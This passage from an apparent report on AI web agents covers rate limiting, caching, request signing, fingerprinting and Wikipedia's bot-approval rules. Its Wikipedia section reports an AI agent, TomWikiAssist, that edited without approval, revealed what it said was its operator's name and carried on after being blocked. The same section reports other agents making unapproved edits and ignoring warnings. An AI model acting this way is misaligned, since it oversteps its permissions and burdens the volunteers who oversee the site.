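Agents need to spread their retries out at random as well as delay them. If a server refuses 10,000 agents at the same moment and each waits exactly 64 seconds, they all return together and overload it again. If each agent instead picks a random moment within those 64 seconds, the server gets about 156 requests a second on average. When the server specifies a wait in a Retry-After header, the random time needs to be added after that wait.

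Agents can avoid many requests by storing copies of pages. An agent that needs a page twice should keep it, and agents working for different people can share a copy of a public page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already do this. They also found that these services largely ignore Cache-Control, the header that sets how long a copy may be reused, so answers could be out of date by 30 minutes to more than a day. An operator can avoid most of that by reusing a copy only for as long as the header allows, then checking with the server whether the page has changed. If it hasn't, the server sends a short reply instead of the whole page. Pages behind a user's login should never go into a shared store.

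An operator who needs a large part of a site should look for a bulk download or an API first. Either can replace thousands of page views with a few requests. Wikimedia puts bulk downloads at the top of its policy.

Bots can use a bulk download only if the site offers one. In a comment under the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia had not offered a public bulk download of its media files for more than a decade, although demand for those files was driving much of the load. Wikimedia's policy limits media downloads to 25 megabits a second. If the 144 million files averaged four megabytes, a bot that obeyed the limit would need nearly six years to copy them. Mueller replied that scrapers also take material that is available in bulk, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. Both points seem right, and the behaviour of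 scrapers at git.kernel.org supports Mueller's.

### Pacing a fleet

Suppose a company's agent has a million users, and each gives it one task a day that takes 20 pages. On average the fleet fetches

1,000,000 × 20 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 231 pages a second.

Spread over many thousands of sites, that is unlikely to trouble anyone. But suppose 10,000 of those users schedule a task for nine o'clock, when a popular venue puts its tickets on sale. If each agent fetches 20 pages from the venue's site within a minute, the site receives

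10,000 × 20 ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 3,333 requests a second.

That is 200,000 requests in a minute. For comparison, Fastly, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, reported peaks of up to 39,000 requests a minute from AI bots in 2025. The calculation leaves out the images and scripts that agents using ordinary browsers would load with each page.

Each agent in this example is polite on its own, fetching one page every three seconds. Limiting each agent to one request a second would change nothing, because the fleet could still make 10,000 requests a second. The total allowance grows with every agent the operator adds. Weinberg's respondents described swarms like this, where each bot behaved well and the site still went down. Ryabitsev says outages at git.kernel.org usually come from badly designed software-testing systems that copy the same code from 20 machines at once, rather than from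 scrapers.

The limit therefore has to be set for each site and shared by all the agents. They send their requests through one dispatcher, which keeps a count of permits for each site. It might add five permits a second to the venue's count, up to a small maximum, and subtract one for each fetch. When the count is zero, requests wait in a queue. The venue then gets about five requests a second whether ten agents or ten thousand start at nine o'clock.

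At that rate the 200,000 fetches would take just over 11 hours, by which time the tickets would be gone. If the agents request only 500 different public pages between them, the dispatcher can fetch each page once and share the copies, which takes 100 seconds. Sharing doesn't work for steps that differ by user, such as paying, so the operator has to ask the site for a higher limit for those steps or tell some users that they will have to wait.

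An account should cover all the sites one organisation runs, since Wikimedia counts a bot's requests across all its sites together. It should also cover every team at the operator's company, because several teams at a large company may take the same data without the company knowing, as Petrillo and Müller observed in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. When one agent gets a "slow down" reply, the dispatcher should pause the others too.

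Some sites themselves set request limits that many users share. SoundCloud's *Rate Limits* sets a default of about 100 requests a minute for an entire application, so an agent product with 10,000 users would have one request per user every 100 minutes. MusicBrainz, a free music database, has capped all programs that don't identify themselves at a combined 50 requests a second. Speckhahn (2011) hit this cap after inserting a single CD, because the music player sent no user-agent string and unidentified programs were together making 50.2 requests a second.

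MusicBrainz also asks developers not to make their programs run at a fixed time, even three in the morning, because users in different time zones would still produce a burst of requests at the start of every hour. Tasks that nobody is waiting for should start at random times through the day.

A dispatcher has no record of the requests that other companies' agents send. If ten operators each have a budget of five requests a second for a site, the site can receive 50 a second, and only the site's owner can measure the total. An operator should therefore lower its budget when a site's replies slow down, without waiting for an error.

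### Puzzles, blocks and their side effects

When bots ignore a site's requests for restraint, the site can make each visitor solve a computational puzzle that takes many attempts to solve but only one to check. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains that a server can withhold its resources until the visitor has solved the puzzle, an approach related to earlier proposals against junk mail. Anubis, a free program that many sites now use, requires the visitor's browser to find a text whose SHA-256 checksum begins with a set number of zeros. The only known method is to keep guessing. Each digit of the checksum has 16 possible values, so four zeros take about 65,000 guesses on average and five take about a million.

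At git.kernel.org, a puzzle requiring four zeros stopped the bots for a few months. When the bots began solving it, the administrators required five zeros, which worked for a few more months. The site now gets about six million requests a day for individual changes to the code. The puzzle turns away 66% of them, and another 33% arrive with a solution. Ryabitsev estimates that legitimate requests make up about 2% of the site's traffic.

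The bots returned because solving the puzzles takes them little computing power. About two million requests a day get through. If each request needed its own million guesses, and one processor core made five million guesses a second, five cores could solve all the puzzles. The site uses about three times as many cores to build the pages, so the scrapers may be using less computing power than the site. A reader on a phone waits several seconds while the device becomes uncomfortably warm. Fayolle and colleagues note that bots can also send the puzzles to faster machines, and that Anubis's documentation recommends combining it with other defences. Puzzles are still worth having for a site that is about to collapse, because they turn away two thirds of the requests, but making them harder hurts phone users before it hurts a well-funded scraper.

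Blocking hinders scrapers more, but it also shuts out more legitimate users. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026. Blocks by name miss bots that pretend to be browsers. Blocks by IP address do little against swarms that use millions of home connections, each for four or five requests. Some of Weinberg's respondents therefore blocked whole countries, including Brazil and Singapore, and lost their readers there. One collection's Cloudflare service mistook a school for a bot, and the collection had no way to let the school back in. Most respondents were wary of requiring a login, partly because their purpose was to make their collections public.

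Blocking also affects archives and small research crawlers. Ansar, Sperotto and Holz studied sites that refuse requests from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many researchers use. Their summary in IRTF's *Agenda IETF123* (2025) reports that at least 1.68% of sites explicitly refused it, and that 80% of those sites blocked every request. The share is small, but a researcher using the collection may not know which sites are missing.

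Wikimedia allows more requests from visitors that identify themselves better. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* lists hourly limits of 500 API requests for a visitor known only by its IP address, 10,000 for a bot that logs in, and much more for bots that a wiki community has approved. This seems fairer than a puzzle or a blanket block, because a careful operator can earn better access.

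Even so, it takes work to avoid blocking helpful software. In January 2026, before those limits began, a volunteer project's automated tests of its Wikipedia bot software all failed with "too many requests" errors, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *All Github actions tests fails due to 429 status code* (2026) records. *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* describes similar trouble with an education tool. Its developer added a name and contact address to the user-agent string, but Wikimedia still sometimes blocked it. An administrator then made an exception for its IP addresses, but the developer reported that some types of queries still got "too many requests" replies.

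## Showing a website which agent is calling and for whom

The developer of the education tool that Wikimedia kept blocking had followed good practice by putting a name and contact address in the tool's user-agent string, but anyone could have copied that string. A site that wants to give one agent better access than another needs identification that an impostor can't copy. The available methods range from a label that offers no proof of identity to a cryptographic signature on each request.

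### Names and addresses

The user-agent string is easy to fake. Some sites also use it to decide how to display a page, so an agent that drives Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may have to send Chromium's user-agent string even if its operator is willing to name the agent. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives both problems as reasons for a new way to identify bots.

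A bot can gain access to a website by copying the name of one the site favours. At Duke University, Googlebot kept its access when robots.txt barred most other bots. Kim and colleagues looked for impostors there by checking which network each visit came from. If more than 90% of the visits under one name came from a single company's network, they treated the rest as probable spoofing. They suspected that 18 bots had been impersonated in this way. For Googlebot, 33 of 9,103 visits looked false, and these came from more than 20 networks. For Baiduspider, which belongs to the Chinese search engine Baidu, 381 of 15,132 visits looked false.

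The test produces both false positives and false negatives. It flagged AhrefsBot visits as suspicious even when they came from a network named after Ahrefs, the company that runs the bot, and most of the networks it flagged for Baiduspider belong to Chinese telecoms companies that Baidu may well use. It also misses any impostor who rents a server in the same cloud as the real bot, as anyone could do with ClaudeBot, whose main network is Amazon's. Duke's security tools may have removed other impostors before the researchers saw the data, so the low counts are weak evidence that spoofing is rare elsewhere.

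A site can check the name a visitor gives against the visitor's IP address. Some operators publish the addresses their bots use, so the site can check whether the visitor's address is listed. Others support a lookup in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. If a visitor claims to be Googlebot, the site looks up the name registered for the visitor's address and checks that it ends in one of Google's domains. It then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is needed because whoever controls an address can register any name for it, but only Google can make a Google name point to that address.

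This works well for a company with its own addresses. Most small operators rent theirs from a cloud provider, and Meunier and Major point out that little ties a rented address to the business using it. Buying addresses is expensive, and they may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. Nottingham (2026) notes in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a bot loses any good reputation it had when it moves to new addresses. A bot that shares an address can also be penalised for the behaviour of others using it. An agent on a user's laptop has the user's home address, which no operator can sensibly put on a public list.

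A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it can be to tell from names and addresses who sent a request. Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, of getting around robots.txt by labelling its requests as coming from an ordinary person's browser. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeat the accusation as fact in *Whose Agent Are You?*, but Perplexity denied it, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another firm's traffic for Perplexity's. It also said that fetching a page at a user's request is not crawling.

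The second point is the old disagreement about user-triggered fetches. The first is a question of fact, but outsiders can hardly check it because a request with a generic label contains no proof of who sent it. Kim and colleagues' scores for PerplexityBot don't help answer it, because they cover only visits made under the bot's own name. PerplexityBot scored 0.900 when robots.txt limited it to one section of the site and 0.202 under the full ban.

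### Signing each request

With a digital signature, a site no longer has to trust the label or the address. The operator creates two matching keys, which are long numbers. Software signs a text with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. HTTP message signatures, a standard published in February 2024, apply this method to web requests. Web Bot Auth is a proposed set of rules for identifying bots with them. Under Meunier and Major's draft, it works as follows:

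1. The operator publishes its public key in a file at a fixed place on its own domain, and keeps the private key secret.
2. For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text. This has to include the name of the site it is visiting, the web address that leads to the operator's keys, the times when the signature starts and expires, and an identifier for the key.
3. The software signs the text. It adds three headers to the request, which hold the signature, a list of what the signature covers and the address for finding the keys.
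4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests. A company such as Cloudflare can do the checking for all the sites it serves.
5. The site applies whatever policy it has for that operator. If it couldn't get the key, perhaps because the operator's server was down, it should treat the request as unverified, which is different from finding a false signature.

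An agent fetching a venue's ticket page might send this, with the key identifier and signature shortened:

```
GET /tickets HTTP/1.1
Host: venue.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796464800;
    expires=1796465100;keyid="aB3x...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k3Zt...:
```

`@authority` stands for the venue's host name. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature is valid for five minutes.

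A valid signature proves that whoever signed the listed parts of the request holds the private key for a public key published at `agents.example`. The venue can therefore recognise a returning visitor even if its IP address has changed. The signature is not evidence that the visitor is honest or has permission to buy tickets. A fraudster can register a similar-looking domain, publish a key there and send valid signatures. An operator with a bad record can also switch to a new domain.

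The signature protects only what is on the list. Without `@method` and `@path`, which are optional, the same signature would work until it expired for any page on the venue's site, and for submitting an order as well as reading. Anyone with a copy, such as a company relaying the agent's traffic, could reuse it. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, but a few minutes is safer. The signature doesn't cover the contents of a submitted form unless the agent adds a checksum of them. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only take down the public key and wait for sites to refresh their copies.

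Most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major insist that a site's operator can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is a person or a program.

The standard is behind schedule. Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts in May 2025, along with a working demonstration, and the IETF approved a working group that October. The group's charter (IETF, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*) set a date of April 2026 for sending the technical specifications to the committee that approves standards, but the main draft, whose authors work at Cloudflare and Google, became an official document of the group only on 1 September 2026. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish details about its agent, such as its purpose and expected request rate, in a standard format.

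Some companies have started without waiting for the final version. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web agent, signs its requests. Akamai describes how its servers validate signatures for the sites it protects, and Cloudflare has published software for signing requests and checking signatures. It is unclear how much agent traffic carries a signature.

An operator can start signing requests now, because signing needs no prior arrangement with any site. Each agent product should have its own key, and signatures should cover the request's method and path. The private key should be kept in the code that sends requests, where the model can't access it, because a hostile page might otherwise get the model to reveal it. If the pages it visits display properly with a fixed name in its user-agent string, the agent should still use one, because site owners write robots.txt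 rules for agents by name.

### Identifying the agent's user

A signature from an agent service doesn't distinguish between its customers. The IETF's charter excludes authentication of the end user, and Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person because sites could use the key to track that person. But sites have a practical reason to tell customers apart. If one customer sends an agent to buy up tickets under several accounts, a venue that can't tell that customer from the service's other customers has to block all of them or put up with the abuse.

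Akamai describes two schemes that can supply this information. In KYAPay, from the company Skyfire, an operator registers its agent and receives an encrypted token to send with each request. The token can identify the person the agent acts for. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol gives a merchant the user's identity and payment details. Sharing these is reasonable for a purchase, since the merchant usually learns the buyer's name anyway. But Akamai also suggests that site owners could use such identifying details to contact people whose agents had only collected information. Someone who asks an assistant to compare cameras probably doesn't want messages from every shop the assistant visited.

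A pseudonym would be enough for most reading. The operator could give each user a different random label for each site and put it in an extra signed header, which the draft allows. A site could then limit or block one user without learning their name, and two sites could not match their records by comparing labels. The operator would keep the list linking labels to people in case of a serious complaint.

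A site still would not know whether the user had approved a particular action. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent works through a remote browser service, and both sign the request. The site can tell that the service passed on a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the service to act for it. The draft leaves rules for delegation to a later document. A signature that only software reads may also not satisfy laws requiring bots to disclose themselves to people.

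### Recognising agents that don't sign

Signatures identify only the agents whose operators choose to use them, so a site has to rely on fingerprinting for the rest. Fayolle and colleagues tested twelve tools on nine test sites, and two of the six agents got past every defence with at least one of the models tested. To measure how much each kind of trait helps to identify a visitor, they trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and had it identify the type of visitor in the remainder.

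| Information available to the classifier | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Encryption greeting | 45% |
| IP address and network owner | 60% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser traits | 93% |
| Everything | 99% |

Agents on a user's own machine were hard to identify from the first two kinds of information, because they share an internet connection and often a browser with the user. Agents running in the cloud were easier to identify. Attempts to hide an agent often backfired because they made its traits contradict each other, and in some cases they led a defence to block the agent.

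Websites can use behaviour on the page to distinguish agents whose browsers look the same. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and use a forum on a test site. Browser traits were of limited help where several agents shared a browser, but the agents' typing, scrolling and mouse movements differed from people's and from one another's. A classifier using both browser traits and behaviour detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one.

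Kang and colleagues combined network traits with behaviour and identified people, ordinary crawlers and six agents with 100% accuracy. Their classifier had less data early in a visit, and after three requests its F1 score, which falls with both missed and mistaken identifications, was only somewhat above 60%.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the language model inside an agent from its clicks, keypresses and timing. They ran 14 models in the same agent program. F1 scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, where guessing would give about 7%. A classifier trained on one agent program did little better than chance on another, though training on both restored most of its accuracy. A hostile site could use such a classifier to pick an attack that works on a particular model, so fingerprinting is a risk even for operators with nothing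 to hide.

These results come from small groups of test visitors, and the errors could matter much more on a busy site. Suppose agents make 1,000 of a site's 100,000 daily visits, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of visits by people. Blocking every flagged visit would turn away 1,000 visits by agents and 990 by people.

### When it pays to declare an agent

In Fayolle and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests, was the only one of the six agents that never got past Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA. The researchers suspected something in its headers, but there is no evidence that the signature caused the failure. Still, operators may doubt that signing is useful if their signed agents get stuck where unsigned ones get through.

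The decision depends on four quantities. Let *d* be the share of visits on which sites admit the agent if it declares itself, and *u* the share if it doesn't. Let *p* be the chance, on each undeclared visit, that a site works out who the operator is and punishes it, and *L* the cost of that punishment in lost successful visits. Declaring pays when

*d* > *u* − *p* × *L*.

Nobody appears to have measured *d* and *u* for the same agent, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose sites admit 60% of declared visits and 90% of undeclared ones. Over 10,000 visits, an operator that declares its agent completes 6,000, while one that conceals it completes 9,000. If nobody punishes concealment, declaring is the better choice only when sites admit more than 90% of declared visits. The table shows how large the punishment must be to make declaring the better choice at lower admission rates.

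| Declared visits admitted | Successful visits a punishment must cost, if sites catch 1 in 100 | If sites catch 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | More than 30 | More than 6 |
| 80% | More than 10 | More than 2 |
| 88% | More than 2 | More than 0.4 |

For a one-time visitor, declaring itself would be worthwhile only if it made admission more likely. An operator whose agents complete a hundred visits to a shop every day would lose 30 of those visits within hours of a ban. A ban by a company that protects many sites would do far more harm to the operator, provided the company had identified the right one.

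Sites can do much to encourage agents to declare themselves by admitting more of those that do. In the table, catching five times as many undeclared agents cuts the necessary punishment to a fifth, while raising admission from 60% to 88% cuts it to a fifteenth. A site can also reward declared agents without giving them unlimited access. Wikimedia, for example, allows bots that log in to make more requests.

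A site that refuses every declared agent gives operators the strongest reason to stop declaring their agents. An operator that respects the refusal loses access, while a less scrupulous competitor gets in by not declaring its own. The site's owner may have good reasons for the ban, but it will mostly keep out the agents that were willing to obey it.

Better access has to depend on the signature, because a site that relies on the name alone also gives that access to anyone who copies the name. Email providers had the same problem with forged senders long before agents existed.

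### Objections to compulsory identification

The draft leaves signing voluntary, but sites could make it compulsory in practice by blocking any automated visitor without an acceptable signature. Nottingham collected the objections to this for the working group.

One objection to having agents identify themselves is that it would keep newcomers out. If sites admit only bots they know, a new search engine or a small developer's agent can't build the record it needs for admission. The usual reply is that small operators are already at a disadvantage because sites judge them by rented IP addresses, and that a signature would give them an identity they could take from one cloud provider to another for little more than the price of a domain. That is a good answer to concerns about the cost of identification, but sites that admit only approved bots would still exclude a newcomer with a valid signature.

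Another objection is that blocking bots more precisely gives sites more control over how people use the web, including people who rely on accessibility tools or send an agent to read for them. Some participants also see bots as a check on powerful sites. Nottingham replies that some bots are powerful too, so it isn't obvious which side needs protection.

Companies that check signatures for many sites could gain more power than any single site. One of them is Cloudflare, which also employs a co-author of the draft. Each site can check signatures itself and set its own policy, but a small site will probably keep its provider's default settings, and a developer whom that provider rejects could lose access to a large part of the web. The working group's charter requires the group to address the effects on the web's openness.

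The loss of privacy would be uneven. To a site, a customer of a large agent service is one of perhaps millions, but someone who runs a personal agent from their own domain would be recognisable on every signed visit.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way for a bot to show that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. The bot first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might require a registered company or a payment of $100 before issuing an endorsement. At a new site, the bot shows that it holds a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving one fact without disclosing anything else. The site, or a service working for it, then gives the bot a credential good for a limited number of requests. The site can enforce that limit, but it can't use the credential to link the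 bot's visits or single the bot out.

The same anonymity prevents a site from using the credential to ban a particular bot, check its behaviour over time or match it to a name in robots.txt. If registration is cheap, an operator can also collect several credentials and multiply its allowance. The system is most convenient with only a few anchors, which would also be gatekeepers because they can refuse to register a bot. Rescorla and Barnes present it as an early draft with little security analysis so far.

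Such a credential would probably be enough for reading public pages, where a site mainly needs to limit the number of requests. An agent that buys, posts or edits can do damage with a single request, so a site has good reason to require a lasting identity for those actions. The site can then complain to the operator or block that agent.

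## Getting approval before an agent edits shared pages

A lasting identity helps a site trace damage after an agent has done it. Wikipedia also tries to prevent damage by requiring bot operators to get permission first. Anyone can edit most of its pages, and volunteers check the changes afterward, so a fast program with a small flaw can leave them with more changes than they have time to check. On the English edition, a volunteer committee called the Bot Approvals Group has reviewed bots in some form since 2004.

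### How a bot gets permission

The procedure below follows Wikipedia's bot policy as it stood in May 2024.

1. The operator needs an ordinary account in good standing and experience with the kind of work the bot will do. The bot gets a separate account, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name. Its user page identifies the operator, who has to repair any damage.
2. The operator files a public request for one defined task. It states precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person will supervise it, and it links to discussions in which other editors supported the idea.
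3. Editors and members of the Approvals Group ask questions. The bot has to be harmless and useful, waste no resources and do only what editors have agreed on.
4. The group usually sets a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and corrects its mistakes.
5. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task and the account gets a "bot" flag. Wikipedia's list of recent changes then hides the bot's edits by default, so fewer people see them.
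6. The bot runs slowly enough for people to review its work when necessary. Without explicit approval, it should make no more than 20 edits a minute.
7. The operator answers questions and complaints on Wikipedia, promptly and civilly, and does not use the bot's account to do so.
8. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or strays from its task, and can block an unapproved one without warning.

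A completely new task usually needs a new request, and other language editions may have their own procedures. Operators don't need approval to run a few tests on practice pages or to let a bot edit their own user pages.

The later steps matter because the trial may not reveal much. In an undated comment on Wikipedia's talk page for bot approval requests (*Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*), an editor complained that a trial of 50 edits or two days tested only a bot's technical merits. The editor wrote that few outsiders joined the discussions and that people started to care about a bot's approval only once it did something they disliked. Practice may have changed since then. Requests can also be vaguer than the policy suggests. In the 2020 request *DeltaQuadBot 8*, the operator described the source code as "Ever changing code" and estimated the number of pages affected as "infinite".

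### Addbot, a large job with approval

Wikipedia articles used to contain hidden links to the same article in other languages, such as from "Japan" in English to "Japon" in French. Dozens of bots kept these links up to date. The links were later stored in a central database called Wikidata, so the old ones in the articles became redundant and had to be removed.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how Adam Shoreland, an employee of Wikimedia Deutschland in Berlin, sought approval for his bot, Addbot, to remove the links. He asked the Approvals Group on 14 February 2013, in his 32nd task request for the bot. Addbot would look up each English article in Wikidata and, if it found the article there, delete the links that Wikidata already held. Members of the group discussed the request and approved a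 full run within two days.

Shoreland also got approval from many other language editions, and general approval for those too small to have their own procedure. A central page showed where Addbot had permission and when it would run. Between 5 and 25 March, the bot removed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to the English Wikipedia, or about 7,000 a day. Geiger and Halfaker found that it finished the job as planned with no major objections, although someone who looked only at the edit records might conclude that it was out of control.

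Such a large change could be approved in two days because little was left to decide. Editors had already moved the links to Wikidata, so Addbot had no judgments to make about what an article should say. Anyone could check a removal by comparing the article with Wikidata. Reviewers could also look up Shoreland's long record. A bot can still cause trouble after approval if its operator expands the job. Geiger and Halfaker mention a developer on the German Wikipedia who did this and started a controversy.

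### TomWikiAssist, an agent without approval

In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia's coverage of AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account. The account belonged to an agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, a program that let it act autonomously. On 6 March, volunteers who review new articles recognised its prose as machine-written. The agent replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page taking responsibility for checking its own content.

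An editor then blocked the account for running unapproved bot scripts, according to Gizmodo. In a blog post on 12 March, the agent acknowledged that it had not filed for approval and that the block followed policy.

A blocked user can normally still write on their own talk page. The editor who blocked TomWikiAssist used that page to ask what the agent had been for, and it answered at length, volunteering what it said was its operator's full name. After another editor tried to shut it down, it posted a complaint accusing editors of incivility and harassment, and asked others to file it formally because the block prevented it from doing so itself. Editors then blocked it from the talk page too, and it continued on its blog and on a social network for AI agents. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent insisting that it chose its own subjects. A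 stop phrase had stopped the agent once but failed the second time, apparently because the operator had changed the code in between.

The articles did little harm. The Wikipedian calls one of them, about the betting site Long Bets, a competent summary. Most of the harm came from the time volunteers spent finding out things they would have learned on the first day from a request for approval, such as who ran the account and what it was supposed to do. They could not rely on the name the agent gave, because a model can invent one. If the name was right, the agent may have broken Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing a user's identity. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) later identified the operator as a technology executive. The agent's promise to take responsibility meant little, because the operator is responsible under the bot policy.

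Other agents have been less open. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited a range of articles through home internet connections and ignored warnings. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it believed were run by OpenAI had made unapproved edits (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). According to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), none of these edits were on pages that general readers see.

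### The 2026 rule on text from language models

English Wikipedia tightened its rules on machine-written text that same March. The older guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, dated from November 2025 and ruled out only new articles written from scratch. On 20 March 2026 editors adopted a much broader ban, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

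- Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some of them after review, provided the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language edition, under a separate guideline.

A week later, the text quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits" instead of "refinements". Wikipedia's information page on large language models interprets "basic copyedits" narrowly, as spelling, punctuation, simple formatting and minimal style changes such as splitting a very long sentence.

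The vote was 40 to 2, a small turnout for a site of Wikipedia's size. That count comes from Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* and is consistent with the "more than 40 editors" reported in Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Beutler Ink adds that TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the ban, although the timing suggests otherwise. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that it addressed growing problems with both people and agents. The German-language Wikipedia had already adopted a similar ban in February, with almost two thirds in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

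Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content now lets editors undo a series of a user's edits without reviewing each one, once they have established that the user has a history of using AI. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. Whoever removes the text should link to a discussion justifying the removal and invite any editor to restore the text and take responsibility for it.

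The June 2026 version of the information page has no separate rule for agents. It advises against using language models for unapproved bot-like editing "or anything approaching bot-like editing". It also tells editors not to have a model write their comments, because a comment that doesn't represent a person's thoughts isn't useful in a discussion. Other editors may strike or hide such comments.

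An approved bot also has to follow the site's other guidelines, so an operator who wants an agent to write English Wikipedia articles is very unlikely to get approval, however good the agent is. Narrow maintenance tasks, such as replacing a dead link with an archived copy, remain possible, and so does finding problems for people to fix. The information page allows editors to use a model to look for repetition in a long article, or for a summary box that contradicts the text. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested in AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but he would not let them edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". The agent should report to its operator, who can check the finding and raise it in their own words.

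### Does the old rule already cover agents?

Editors had been arguing about agents since mid-February, in a discussion that drew over 140 comments from more than 36 people. Some thought Wikipedia's existing bot policy was enough, and its wording supports them. The policy defines bots by whether they make changes without further human decisions, regardless of the technology they use. Any bot that edits pages, uploads files or creates accounts needs approval for each of those tasks. If it is unclear whether something counts as a bot, the Approvals Group decides. Editors also blocked TomWikiAssist under this policy, two weeks before the broader ban on machine-written text existed.

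Others pointed out that an agent can be a problem without editing quickly or in bulk. Volunteers used to notice an unapproved bot by its speed, but TomWikiAssist worked at the pace of a person, and nothing in the existing system was meant to catch a bot that slow. One editor thought that anyone in the discussion could build an agent that edited Wikipedia undetected.

The first group seems right about what the rule says. An agent that edits by itself is a bot under the policy, so an operator can't claim that the rules have a gap. But the second group seems right about how well the rule can work, because the approval procedure assumes that somebody can define the task in advance and test it. A separate rule for agents would face the same difficulty. No approval process can catch agents that never apply, so they have to be detected separately.

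### What a trial can establish

Suppose a bot makes 50 trial edits without a mistake. If it makes mistakes at a rate *p*, and each edit is an independent draw, the chance of a clean trial is

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

A bot that makes mistakes in 5.8% of its edits still has a 5% chance of completing the trial without one, so a clean trial does not rule out an error rate that high. Over 146,614 edits, that rate would produce about 8,500 mistakes. To rule out an error rate above one in a thousand with the same 95% confidence, the bot would need to make about 3,000 edits without a mistake.

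Reviewers didn't have to rely on this arithmetic for Addbot, because they could read its script and pick pages that tested each instruction. An agent's edits are much closer to independent draws, because nobody can list in advance the cases it will treat differently. The count also starts again whenever the operator changes the model or rewrites the prompt, yet the policy lets operators make small changes without a new request. If an agent picks its own subjects, 3,000 good edits about forecasting are only weak evidence that it will edit biographies of living people well.

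The bot policy already calls for caution with edits that require judgment. Unsupervised bots are not supposed to correct even spelling, because their operators can't foresee every case where an apparent mistake is correct, such as in a quotation from an old letter. A language model can often recognise such a quotation, which weakens the reason for the restriction. But an operator who wants an exception has to show that the bot will make no wrong corrections, and that is harder to show for a model than for a script with a fixed list of changes.

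Editors can also grant an exception that lets a bot work unsupervised with a known rate of mistakes, as they have for bots that remove vandalism. This is probably the best precedent for agents, because reviewers can measure how often the bot is wrong and decide whether the benefit justifies the mistakes, without having to predict each edit.

Limits on speed also need rethinking, because a limit for agents should depend on how long their edits take to check. A single bot is normally allowed twenty edits a minute, which may be manageable when they all apply the same rule, because a reviewer can check a sample. Suppose an operator runs 20 agents, and each adds a paragraph to an article every ten minutes. Together they make only two edits a minute, but that adds up to 2,880 paragraphs a day. If a volunteer needs five minutes to check each one against its sources, the agents create 240 hours of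 work a day.

### What automated policing costs newcomers

Stricter policing also affects people. Geiger and Halfaker note that earlier researchers had raised concerns about anti-vandalism bots undoing human newcomers' first contributions, and that some newcomers do not know whether they are dealing with a person or a bot. Unlike an experienced editor, a newcomer may not know that they can restore text a bot removed by mistake and report the bot. The removal may be the only response they ever get.

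An error rate that looks acceptable overall can be too high for new accounts. If a bot undoes one good edit in a thousand, that average doesn't show whether the undone edits came mostly from regulars or mostly from people making their first edit. Anyone who proposes an agent for this kind of work should measure the two groups separately and have a person read the appeals.

The search for undeclared agents carries the same risk. A new account that suddenly adds long, fluent paragraphs could be an agent or a person, such as a retired teacher. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models requires more than stylistic signs before editors impose sanctions, because some people write like models. Undoing a user's edits without review saves volunteers a great deal of time if they have judged the user correctly. The risk that a person could lose weeks of work at once if they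 are wrong is a good reason to require the public discussion first.

### What an approval process for agents would have to examine

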